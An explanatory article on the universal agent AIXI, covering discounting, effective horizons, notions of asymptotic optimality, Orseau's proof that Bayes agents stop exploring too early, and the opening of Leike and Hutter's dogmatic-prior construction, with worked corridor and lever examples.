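# Why AIXI stops exploring too early: asymptotic optimality, geometric discounting and the proposed repairs

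## AIXI, discounting and what it means to learn to act optimally

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts a sequence by averaging over all computable explanations of it, with more weight on the simpler ones. Sequential decision theory finds the best plan for an agent that already knows the relevant probabilities. AIXI replaces those known probabilities with Solomonoff's average. No computer can run AIXI, because no finite computation evaluates that average exactly, so it serves as a theoretical benchmark. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes it as a theoretical gold standard for single agents.

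An agent in an unknown world has to divide its time between trying things out (exploration) and collecting rewards from what it already knows (exploitation). Hutter expected AIXI to balance the two well enough to act, in the long run, as well as an agent that knew its world. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not, because it stops exploring too early. His result and the later repairs depend on the exact definitions of "value", "horizon" and "in the long run".

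### The agent and its environment

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move its motors, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward might come from a human supervisor. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$.

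A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after every possible history:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

An environment $\nu$ is the matching rule on the other side of the loop. It gives the probability of each percept after every history and action:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Most of the literature on learning from rewards assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. In AIXI's setting, the next percept may depend on the entire history. An environment can behave one way for a million steps and then change permanently, and it can contain states that the agent can never leave. Nearly all of AIXI's problems come from allowing environments this general.

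The agent does not know the true environment $\mu$, only that it belongs to some countable class $\mathcal{M}$. For AIXI, this class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute (strictly, every one whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). The assumption that $\mu$ belongs to this class is weak. Leike points out that current physical theories are computable and that no evidence suggests the physical universe is not.

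Each environment in the class starts with a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights sum to at most 1. The universal mixture $\xi$ is the weighted average of them all:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Here $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ is the weight of $\nu$ after Bayes' rule updates it on the history. Environments gain weight if they gave the actual percepts a high probability and lose weight if they gave them a low one. If a deterministic environment gets a single percept wrong, its weight drops to zero and stays there.

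The usual prior is $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose program is 20 bits longer than another's starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. Program length depends on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs, which acts as the programming language. This dependence turned out to matter a good deal, though Hutter had thought it slight.

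AIXI is the policy that is optimal in the mixture. After every history it maximises expected discounted reward as if $\xi$ were the true environment:

$$\pi^*_\xi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}^\pi_\xi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\xi$ is the average over the futures that $\pi$ would meet in $\xi$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of the reward at step $k$. Hutter's original version gave the agent a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and added up the rewards without discounting, but studying long-run behavior requires an infinite lifetime. A Bayes agent is defined in the same way for any class of environments and any prior over that class, and AIXI is the Bayes agent with a universal prior.

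In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) writes AIXI's plan for a finite lifetime as a single expression that alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over the percepts that might follow, step after step until the lifetime ends. So when AIXI considers an action, it already takes into account that the resulting percept will change its beliefs and that it will then act on the new beliefs. The calculation therefore gives a definite value to an action that earns no reward now but resolves uncertainty. AIXI explores, without a separate exploration rule, whenever it expects the information to increase later reward by more than the reward it gives up to get it. This is why people thought Bayesian agents had solved the exploration problem in principle.

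### Discounted value and the effective horizon

An infinite sum of rewards can diverge, so the weights $\gamma_k$ must have a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \ldots$ for the weight that remains at step $t$. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

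and the optimal value $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest that any policy can reach from there. Division by $\Gamma_t$ keeps every value between 0 and 1. An agent that will receive a reward of 1/2 at every future step has value 1/2, whatever its age.

The remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ shrinks to zero as the agent ages. Without dividing by it, the difference in value between the best policy and the worst one would also shrink to zero, and every agent would count as asymptotically optimal.

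Geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, is by far the most common choice. The remaining weight is then $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$, and the value becomes the expectation of $(1-\gamma)(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \ldots)$. The weights in this sum don't depend on the agent's age, so a reward ten steps away counts as much for an old agent as for a young one.

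How far ahead does such an agent look? Formally it looks forever, but the distant future weighs almost nothing. The effective horizon measures the stretch that matters:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}$$

The effective horizon is the number of steps it takes for the remaining discount weight to fall to at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its current value. Leike shows that an agent that ignores everything past this point misjudges any value by at most $\varepsilon$.

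Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Under geometric discounting the fraction left after $k$ steps is $\gamma^{t+k}/\gamma^t = 0.9^k$. After 43 steps this is 0.0108, still slightly too much, and after 44 steps it is 0.0097. So the horizon is 44 steps. Since $t$ cancelled, it is 44 steps at age ten and 44 steps at age ten billion. A more patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ looks 459 steps ahead, but that number is just as fixed. (Other discount schedules let the horizon grow with age, which changes several results.)

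Suppose that 44 steps of unrewarded effort would unlock the maximum reward forever after. The agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ values this prospect at 0.0097, so it prefers a safe reward of 0.01 per step.

The original papers use different notations for the horizon. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) indexes it by the weight it covers, so $H_t(p)$ is the smallest $h$ for which the steps from $t$ to $t+h$ carry more than a fraction $p$ of the remaining weight. Later work, including Leike's and, most recently, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), indexes it by the weight left over. The 44-step horizon above is $H_t(0.99) = 43$ in the 2011 notation, one less because the 2011 sum includes both end points.

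A one-step difference is harmless, but confusing the two indices can change the length by much more. In Lattimore and Hutter's proofs, $H_t(1/4)$ is the stretch that carries the first quarter of the weight, about 3 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$. Under the later convention, the same symbol means the stretch that carries the first three quarters, which is 14 steps. From here on, the $\varepsilon$ in $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is always the fraction of the weight left over.

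### Three ways to be optimal in the long run

No agent can act optimally from its first step in every environment, since it has to find out which environment it is in. The reasonable demand is that it should get there eventually. Write $g_t$ for the gap at step $t$ between the optimal value and the agent's own:

$$g_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

Each notion of asymptotic optimality requires this gap to vanish in every environment $\mu$ of the class, but they differ in what "vanish" means. Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak versions, at first for deterministic environments. Leike also discusses a version in mean, which suits agents that randomise.

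| Notion | Condition | Serious mistakes that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | $g_t \to 0$ with probability 1 | Only finitely many of any given size |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} g_k \to 0$ with probability 1 | Infinitely many, if they take up a vanishing share of the time |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[g_t] \to 0$ | Infinitely many, if their probability at step $t$ shrinks to zero |

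Strong asymptotic optimality implies the other two notions. If the gap goes to zero, so does its running average, and because the gap never exceeds 1, its expected value goes to zero too. Neither of the two weaker notions implies the other, as two examples show.

Leike describes an agent with two levers, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. The agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good one otherwise. It errs only 20 times in its first million steps, and its errors keep getting rarer, so the average gap goes to zero and the agent meets the weak standard in this environment. But each time it pulls the bad lever, the gap is at least $1-\gamma$. Both the agent and the levers are deterministic, so the expected gap equals the actual gap. Since that gap does not converge to zero, the agent is not optimal in mean.

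For the other direction, suppose time is divided into blocks that double in length, and block $n$ is bad throughout with probability $1/n$, independently of the others. The expected gap at any step in block $n$ is about $1/n$, which goes to zero. But the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \ldots$ diverges, so with probability 1 infinitely many blocks are bad. Each block is about as long as all the earlier ones together, so at the end of every bad block, at least half of the agent's steps so far have been bad. The running average of the gap therefore does not converge to zero.

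The average in weak asymptotic optimality is a compromise. Lattimore and Hutter, who introduced it, called the average somewhat arbitrary but defended the condition as the weakest of its kind that still makes sense. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) reviewed the optimality notions proposed for AIXI and found that only weak asymptotic optimality was both achievable and non-trivial, but expressed doubt that it was a good criterion.

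In all three, both values in $g_t$ start from the history the agent has actually produced. So $g_t$ compares the agent with the best continuation from that point, not with what it could have achieved by acting differently earlier.

Hutter gave an example in 2000 with two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step ("heaven") and the other to a reward of 0 at every later step ("hell"). The environments differ only in which action is which. No agent can know this in advance, so every agent does as badly as possible in at least one of them if performance is compared from the first step. Once an agent is in hell, however, every policy has value 0, so the agent's value equals the optimal value. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that such an agent counts as optimal from then on, and they regard this as unavoidable for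 learners in environments that permit irreversible mistakes. Asymptotic optimality therefore requires only that an agent eventually make the best of its situation, regardless of how it got there.

### What a Bayes agent learns, and what it does not

Bayes agents do have a strong guarantee, and it comes close enough to asymptotic optimality that the difference needs care. For any policy $\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ in the class,

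$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1 on the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$. This is on-policy value convergence. The first term is what the agent believes its policy to be worth, and the second is what the policy is really worth.

The proof relies on the prior giving the true environment $\mu$ a positive weight. If that weight is one in a million, the mixture assigns every sequence of percepts at least a millionth of its true probability. Each prediction error lowers the mixture's probability for the observed percepts relative to their true probability, so persistent errors would eventually push it below this bound. The errors must therefore shrink toward zero. A 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins extends this from the next percept to the whole infinite future, and once the agent predicts its future correctly, it also values that future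 correctly. The result holds for any discounting and any policy, including AIXI's.

But it covers only the future that $\pi$ leads to. For example, suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has two levers. It knows that lever A gives a reward of 1/2 every time. Lever B gives either always 1 or always 0, and the agent assigns a prior weight of 5% to always 1.

If the agent pulls A forever, its value is 0.5. If it tries B once, it learns which hypothesis about B is true. With probability 0.05 its value is then 1, and with probability 0.95 it has lost one step and goes back to A, for a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The expected value of trying B is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.45 = 0.4775$, which is less than 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls A. It receives the percept it expected, which both hypotheses about B predicted equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 5%. The calculation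 is therefore the same at every later step, and the agent always pulls A.

Suppose B is the good lever. The agent's estimate of its own policy's value is correct from the first step, since it expects 1/2 and gets 1/2. But the optimal value is 1, so the gap is 1/2 at every step, and the agent fails all three notions of asymptotic optimality even though it satisfies on-policy value convergence. The agent is wrong about the value of pulling B, and because it never pulls B, no percept will correct the error.

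In this example, the agent tries B if its prior weight on the good case exceeds $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this threshold is 1/11, so an agent that gave the good case 10% would have tried B at once. For $\gamma = 0.99$ it falls to 1/101, and a weight of 5% is enough. A Bayesian agent explores only when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss, and that depends on its prior and on how far ahead it looks.

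### Hutter's expectation

Hutter hoped that the gap between the two kinds of learning would close for AIXI. His main claim in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) was "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". He argued by analogy with pure prediction, where the agent's outputs do not influence what comes next. Solomonoff had shown that, in that setting, the universal predictor's total expected squared error over all time stays below a finite bound proportional to $K(\mu)$. The mixture with actions converges to the truth similarly, and an agent that knows the truth acts optimally. An agent that plans with the mixture should then approach optimal behaviour, and Hutter expected no other agent to get there faster.

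He also proposed a test that counts the steps in AIXI's own history at which its action differs from the one an informed agent would take in the same position. To pass, the expected share of such steps must go to zero. A fatal first move in the heaven-and-hell example counts as one wrong decision, which he thought fairer than penalizing the agent for every reward it later misses. He suggested weighting each wrong decision by the value it loses, which makes the test very close to the later definition of weak asymptotic optimality. He claimed that AIXI, with a horizon that grows without limit, passes the test in every environment "of relevance". He added the qualifier because he could not rule out some strange environment in which AIXI fails.

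In the same text, Hutter observed that it is not enough for the mixture's predictions to converge along the actions AIXI takes, because they would also have to converge for the alternative actions. He could prove a version of his claim for environments where the first kind of convergence implies the second, but he conceded that this does not hold in some relevant environments. In 2009 he wrote that AIXI is "presumably" optimal but that "victory cannot be claimed yet", and that deciding what optimality should mean for such an agent was probably the hardest open problem about it. Lattimore and Hutter later stated the conjecture precisely, as the claim that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments, and reported that Orseau had refuted it.

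## Orseau's corridor: how AIXI comes to stop exploring

The agent with two levers never tried lever B because its prior gave B too small a chance of being good. A prior weight of 10% instead of 5% would have made it try B, so we can't tell from that example whether a Bayes agent with a sensible prior explores enough. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI does not explore enough, and that no other choice of prior helps. The agents in his result may explore for a long time, but eventually they stop for good. A small example that can be worked out by hand shows why.

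### A corridor that may unlock

An agent is at home and has two actions. If it stays, it receives a reward of 1/2. If it enters a corridor, it receives nothing for $n$ steps, whatever it does, and then reaches a door. If the door was already open when the agent set out, the agent passes through and receives 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise it finds itself back home. The door unlocks at some time $k$, or never, and the agent can't see it from home. (Leike uses environments of this kind to show how much exploration asymptotic optimality demands. The rewards here are different, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

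Let $q$ be the agent's belief that the door unlocks at some time, early or late. Entering the corridor costs $n$ steps without reward in every case. After that, the agent can earn at most 1 per step if the door ever unlocks, and at most 1/2 per step if it never does. With geometric discounting, the value of entering is therefore at most

$$\gamma^n\Big(q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\Big) = \gamma^n\,\frac{1+q}{2}$$

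Staying home forever has value 1/2. So a test of the door can be worthwhile only if

$$q > \gamma^{-n} - 1$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 3$, the threshold is $1/0.729 - 1 = 0.372$. A successful test has value 0.729, a failed test followed by staying home has value 0.3645, and not testing has value 0.5.

As with the two levers, the agent learns nothing from the safe action. So once $q$ falls below the threshold, it stays there, and the agent never enters the corridor again.

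Now give the agent a prior. The hypothesis "never unlocks" gets weight 1/2, and "unlocks at time $k$" gets weight $2^{-k-1}$, which is 1/4 for $k=1$, 1/8 for $k=2$ and so on. These weights sum to 1. A failed test begun at time $s$ rules out every unlocking time up to $s$. The later times have a combined weight of $2^{-s-1}$, so the agent's remaining belief that the door will ever unlock is

$$\frac{2^{-s-1}}{\tfrac{1}{2} + 2^{-s-1}} = \frac{1}{2^s+1}$$

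Even for the earliest possible test, at $s = 1$, this is 1/3, which is below 0.372. A single failed test at any time therefore ends this agent's exploration.

Does it explore at all? It does, but not immediately, because at first the door has probably not had time to unlock. Since the agent will never test twice, its best plan is simply the best time for a single test:

| Test begins at step | Chance of success | Value of the plan at step 1 | Belief in unlocking after a failure |
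|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.456 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.501 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.519 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.526 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.527 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 0.492 | 0.526 | 0.015 |

The Bayes-optimal agent collects 1/2 four times and sets out at step 5.

Suppose the door unlocks at time 10. The agent finds it locked and is home again at step 8. Its belief that the door will ever unlock has fallen from 1/2 to 1/33, so it stays home forever. From step 10 on, an agent that knew about the door would walk straight in and get a value of 0.729. The Bayes agent has value 0.5, and the gap of 0.229 remains at every later step. The weight of the true hypothesis has risen from 1/2048 to 1/1056, and it stays there because the agent no longer does anything that could tell that hypothesis apart from the others.

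A second test, begun at step 10, would have meant giving up a reward of 1/2 at each of three steps. Without it, the agent loses 1/2 at every step after those three. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, almost all of that loss is too far in the future to count for much, and the agent assigns a probability of 97% to there being no loss at all.

Leike points out that this kind of discounting is time consistent, so reaching a history does not change what a Bayes-optimal agent planned to do there. The agent therefore already planned at step 1 to give up after one failure.

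### Patience and other priors

A more patient agent has a lower threshold for exploring. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same three-step corridor, the threshold is 0.0306. A failed test at step 5 leaves a belief of 1/33, or 0.0303, so the agent stops after a failure at step 5 or later. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the threshold is 0.0030, and the agent stops after a failure at step 9 or later. Each tenfold increase in patience delays this point by four steps.

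Those numbers depend on a prior that gives each unlocking time half the weight of the one before. A prior with a fatter tail would keep the agent exploring for longer, but not forever. Under any prior, the weights of all the unlocking times have a finite sum, so the total weight of the times after $s$ shrinks to zero as $s$ grows, while the weight of "never unlocks" stays the same. The agent's belief in unlocking therefore goes to zero as failed tests accumulate, and eventually drops below the fixed threshold $\gamma^{-n}-1$.

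Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with such a fatter tail. Their agent also has $\gamma = 0.9$, a safe action that gives reward 1/2, and a prior weight of 1/2 on the hypothesis that the other, risky action never gives reward. There is no corridor, so the risky action gives reward 1 immediately if its starting time has arrived and 0 otherwise. Starting time $i$, counting from zero, has weight $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$, which falls off far more slowly than $2^{-k-1}$. They show that trying the risky action at time 0 has value 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, but that after a failure at time 100, trying again has value at most 0.455.

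The choice of 100 is larger than necessary. After a failure at time $s$, the agent's belief that the action will ever be rewarded is $1/(s+3)$. The rewards are the same as for the two levers, so the threshold for trying again is also 1/11. A failure at time 9 leaves a belief of 1/12, which is already too low to justify another attempt.

Any agent that tests only finitely often will fail somewhere in this class, because the door may unlock after its last test and the agent will never find out. If $\gamma^n$ exceeds 1/2, the prize is worth the walk, and the gap stays at $\gamma^n - 1/2$ forever. In Leike's version, the safe reward is only $\varepsilon/2$ and the corridor is as long as the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$. He concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, because the environment may change after any given test, and for an entire effective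 horizon each time, because the reward may lie near the end of it.

A Bayes agent has little reason to make such long trips. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the safe reward in Leike's version is 0.005 and the corridor has 44 steps. With a safe reward $b$ in place of 1/2, the threshold becomes $b(\gamma^{-n}-1)/(1-b)$, or 0.51 here, so the agent would have to think it more likely than not that the door will unlock.

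Economists know a milder form of this behaviour from bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines whose payout rates it does not know. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, recall that an agent who discounts future rewards always has some probability of settling, optimally, on an inferior machine. This happens through bad luck, when a good machine pays nothing on the first few pulls and the agent gives it up. Luck plays no part in the corridor, where the agent's one test accurately shows the state of the door at the time, but the door then changes.

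### The general theorem

AIXI is harder to analyse than the agents above because a proof has much less information about what it believes. Its mixture contains every computable environment, including ones where the door opens on the seventh attempt or where staying home stops yielding reward at some later time. Nobody can compute its posterior weights, and there's no guarantee that they concentrate on the correct description of a corridor that AIXI seldom enters.

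Leike's version of the theorem, which he credits to Orseau, applies to any class that contains all computable environments, any prior that gives each member positive weight, and any computable discount function. For each such choice, there is an environment in the class and a time $t_0$ such that, with probability 1, the Bayes agent's gap is exactly 1/2 at every step from $t_0$ on.

The proof first finds an environment $\mu$ in which AIXI is right to stop exploring, and then changes that environment after AIXI has stopped.

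**The corridor.** In $\mu$, staying home again pays 1/2. Entering the corridor at time $t$ leads to $H_t(1/t)$ steps without reward and then back home. There is no door and never any prize. By the definition of the effective horizon, the discount weight that remains when the agent comes out is at most a fraction $1/t$ of what remained when it went in. Rewards never exceed 1, so at the moment of entering, the agent's true value satisfies

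$$V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu(h_{<t}) \le \frac{1}{t}$$

no matter what it does afterwards. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the corridor is 44 steps long at age 100, 66 at age 1,000 and 132 at age one million. The older the agent, the closer an excursion comes to costing it everything it cares about.

**What AIXI would have to believe.** Assume, for contradiction, that AIXI enters the corridor infinitely often. On-policy value convergence applies to AIXI's own policy, so the value that AIXI expects and the value that it really has draw together:

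$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

(The first term is the optimal value in the mixture because AIXI's policy attains that value by definition.) When AIXI enters the corridor, the real value is at most $1/t$, so the expected value must also go to zero along those times. AIXI would therefore have to keep entering the corridor while expecting, more and more accurately, to get almost nothing.

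**A floor under the expected value.** But AIXI could stay home instead, and the mixture can't value that option at almost nothing. The value of any policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by their current posterior weights. One of these environments is $\mu$, where staying home forever is worth 1/2. The others contribute at least zero. So

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \ge V^{\text{stay}}_\xi(h_{<t}) \ge w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,w(\mu)$$

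The last step holds because $\mu$ is the true environment and is deterministic, so it assigns probability 1 to the observed percepts. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of $\mu$ by this probability and divides by the probability that the mixture assigns to the same percepts, which is at most 1. The weight of $\mu$ therefore never falls.

If AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often, its expected value at those times would have to go to zero. But its expected value can never fall below $w(\mu)/2$, a fixed positive number. AIXI therefore enters the corridor only finitely often, and from some time $t_0$ on it stays home.

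This is why the corridor has to get longer. In the small example, a fixed three-step corridor was enough because the agent came to think that staying was worth 1/2 for certain. For AIXI, the proof guarantees only that staying is worth at least $w(\mu)/2$, which may be tiny. If the program for $\mu$ were 20 bits long, this lower bound would be about one in two million, and the argument would not apply until AIXI had run for at least two million steps. A growing corridor eventually pushes the true value of entering below the bound, however small the prior weight of $\mu$ is, whereas a corridor of fixed length would never do so.

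Staying home is optimal in $\mu$, so AIXI's gap there is zero after $t_0$. Let $\mu'$ be an environment that is identical to $\mu$ before $t_0$, but has no corridor from $t_0$ on, so the other action always gives a reward of 1 immediately. We can write a program for $\mu'$ using just the program for $\mu$ and the number $t_0$, so $\mu'$ is computable and belongs to the class.

Up to $t_0$, AIXI receives the same percepts in $\mu'$ as in $\mu$, so it has the same posterior and takes the same actions. After $t_0$ it stays home in $\mu$. Staying home also gives a reward of 1/2 in $\mu'$, so AIXI keeps receiving the same percepts and stays home there too. Its value in $\mu'$ is 1/2 at every step, whereas the optimal value is 1.

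As with the two levers, the gap stays at 1/2, so AIXI fails all three standards of asymptotic optimality. Both environments are deterministic, so noise does not cause the failure.

In the small example, the agent had to cross the corridor to reach the prize. The corridor in $\mu$ is so long that a prize at its far end would be worth almost nothing, even to an agent that knew about it, so $\mu'$ instead offers the prize for a single action. AIXI could double its income in one step, and by the same argument as for $\mu$, the weight it gives to $\mu'$ never falls below its prior value. It still never takes that step, because it also gives weight to environments like $\mu$, in which the same action would make it lose nearly all the reward within its horizon.

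### How special are the bad environments?

The theorem guarantees only one bad environment for each agent, and that environment looks tailored to the agent. The corridor's length depends on the agent's discount function, and the change comes just after the agent stops exploring. How much of this tailoring does the proof need?

Every agent has infinitely many bad environments, because the change can come at any time $T$ after $t_0$ and leave AIXI with a gap of 1/2 from $T$ on. These environments are not especially complex. Specifying $T$ lengthens the program for $\mu$ by little more than the number of binary digits in $T$, which is a little over 20 bits for a $T$ around one million. The environment also does not have to contain the agent's exact discount function, because the proof needs only that the true value of entering the corridor goes to zero. Under geometric discounting, a corridor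 as long as the agent's age $t$ is enough for every $\gamma$, because $\gamma^t$ goes to zero.

Nobody can calculate $t_0$ for AIXI, and the proof puts no upper limit on it because on-policy convergence has no known rate. The proof also gives no estimate of how often AIXI would fail in environments people care about. The failure requires an environment that can change after a long period of stability, or one that contains something hidden that the agent has stopped looking for. Bayes agents can do much better in more forgiving classes of environments.

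### Every computable discount function

The proof works for any discount function, geometric or not, from which a program can calculate the corridor's length, because $\mu$ is then a computable environment. Leike notes that all the usual discount functions are computable. The theorem therefore covers all of them, including those under which the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

An example is $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, which Lattimore and Hutter use for other purposes. Its remaining weight is $\Gamma_t = 1/t$, so the fraction left after $k$ more steps is $t/(t+k)$, which falls to $1/t$ when $k = t^2 - t$. An agent of age 1,000 therefore needs a corridor 999,000 steps long, because it looks much further ahead than any geometric discounter of the same age with a moderate $\gamma$. The value of entering is again at most $1/t$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

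This matters for Hutter's conjecture because he had hoped that a horizon that grows without limit would prevent the failure. A growing horizon helps in some restricted classes of environments, but in the class of all computable environments, the corridor can always grow faster than the horizon. Geometric discounting makes the failure easy to calculate, as with the three-step corridor, but doesn't cause it.

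AIXI stops exploring because it is Bayes-optimal. The contradiction depends on AIXI never taking an action with a lower expected value than staying home. The argument would not apply to an agent that sometimes enters the corridor despite its lower expected value, because the agent's expected value at those moments could fall below $w(\mu)/2$.

### The good-enough effect

Orseau calls this behaviour the "good enough" effect. A Bayes agent eventually concludes that its current strategy is good enough and that it should expect to lose more reward than it gains by exploring further. If the environment then changes, or if some part the agent never examined was always different from what it believed, the agent still follows the same strategy.

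AIXI can stop exploring while it is still quite uncertain about its environment. In the three-step corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that is 63% sure that the door will never unlock has no reason to test it, because finding out isn't worth losing three steps of reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accurately says that AIXI explores only where this is likely to be useful and "naturally stops exploring" once it is sufficiently certain about its environment, but the certainty required can be as low as in this example.

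The 2010 paper showed that AIXI, as then defined, can be suboptimal. Orseau then extended this to agents with an infinite horizon and to any "static" prior, one that the designer fixes in advance and that only Bayes' rule changes afterwards. In their summary a year later, Lattimore and Hutter stated that no Bayes agent with a static prior can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. Choosing a different universal prior therefore would not fix the problem, although some priors make it far worse by keeping the agent from exploring at all.

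The result reminded Lattimore and Hutter of 1986 theorems by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, who showed that a Bayesian who only observes data can fail to converge on the truth. As Lattimore and Hutter note, the details are very different, since AIXI does learn to predict whatever it goes on to observe.

Orseau extended this work in a journal article, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Because the horizon function is computable, the environment can calculate how long its corridor must be. Leike takes his statement of the general theorem from this article. In the abstract, Orseau also added a judgement that was missing from the 2010 abstract. He wrote that AIXI can be suboptimal but that its behaviour is "still the most rational one", and he took this as a sign of how difficult the general learning problem is.

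The two halves of that sentence are compatible because they refer to different standards. At step 8 of the small example, another walk down the corridor has a lower expected value than staying home, given what the agent knows. An agent that went anyway would do better if the door unlocked at time 10 and the agent happened to set out after that, but it would do worse on average over its own beliefs. Asymptotic optimality instead requires success in every environment of the class, including those to which the agent gives a weight of one in a thousand. Whether an agent should meet that requirement is a separate dispute, largely about environments where exploring can do permanent damage.

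## The dogmatic prior: a Bayesian agent that never tries anything else

Orseau's agents may explore for a long time before they stop, but in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed agents that may never explore at all. Each is still an AIXI agent, because it plans optimally under a prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight. The problem comes from the choice of universal Turing machine, which determines the program lengths in the prior and which the definition of AIXI leaves open.

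For pure prediction, the choice of universal machine is nearly harmless. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs once it has a translator of some fixed length, so the two machines' priors differ by at most a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that theorists have therefore treated the choice as largely insignificant. For a deterministic sequence, Leike bounds the number of wrong predictions by the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. If a worse machine makes every program 7 bits longer, the bound rises by 7 errors over all time. AIXI has no such guarantee, and 7 bits can be enough to stop it from ever exploring.

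### A threat that the agent never tests

Pick any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Define an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, giving every percept exactly the probability that $\xi$ gives it. At the first action that $\pi$ would not have taken, $\nu$ turns into hell and pays 0 at that step and at every later one. Now mix the two:

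$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every computable environment still has a positive weight in $\xi'$, through the second term, so $\xi'$ is also a universal mixture. (The two weights sum to less than 1, which the definition allows.)

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and has seen the history $h$. Both components gave the observed percepts the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged:

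$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

This holds after one step and after a billion. No percept that the agent can receive while it follows $\pi$ counts against the threat.

If the agent goes on following $\pi$, the two components also agree about the future, so it values $\pi$ exactly as an agent with the ordinary mixture would, at $V^\pi_\xi(h)$. If it deviates, $\nu$ contributes nothing. The other component has weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ and can contribute a value of at most 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most

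$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

and whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the only optimal action is the one that $\pi$ prescribes. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior.

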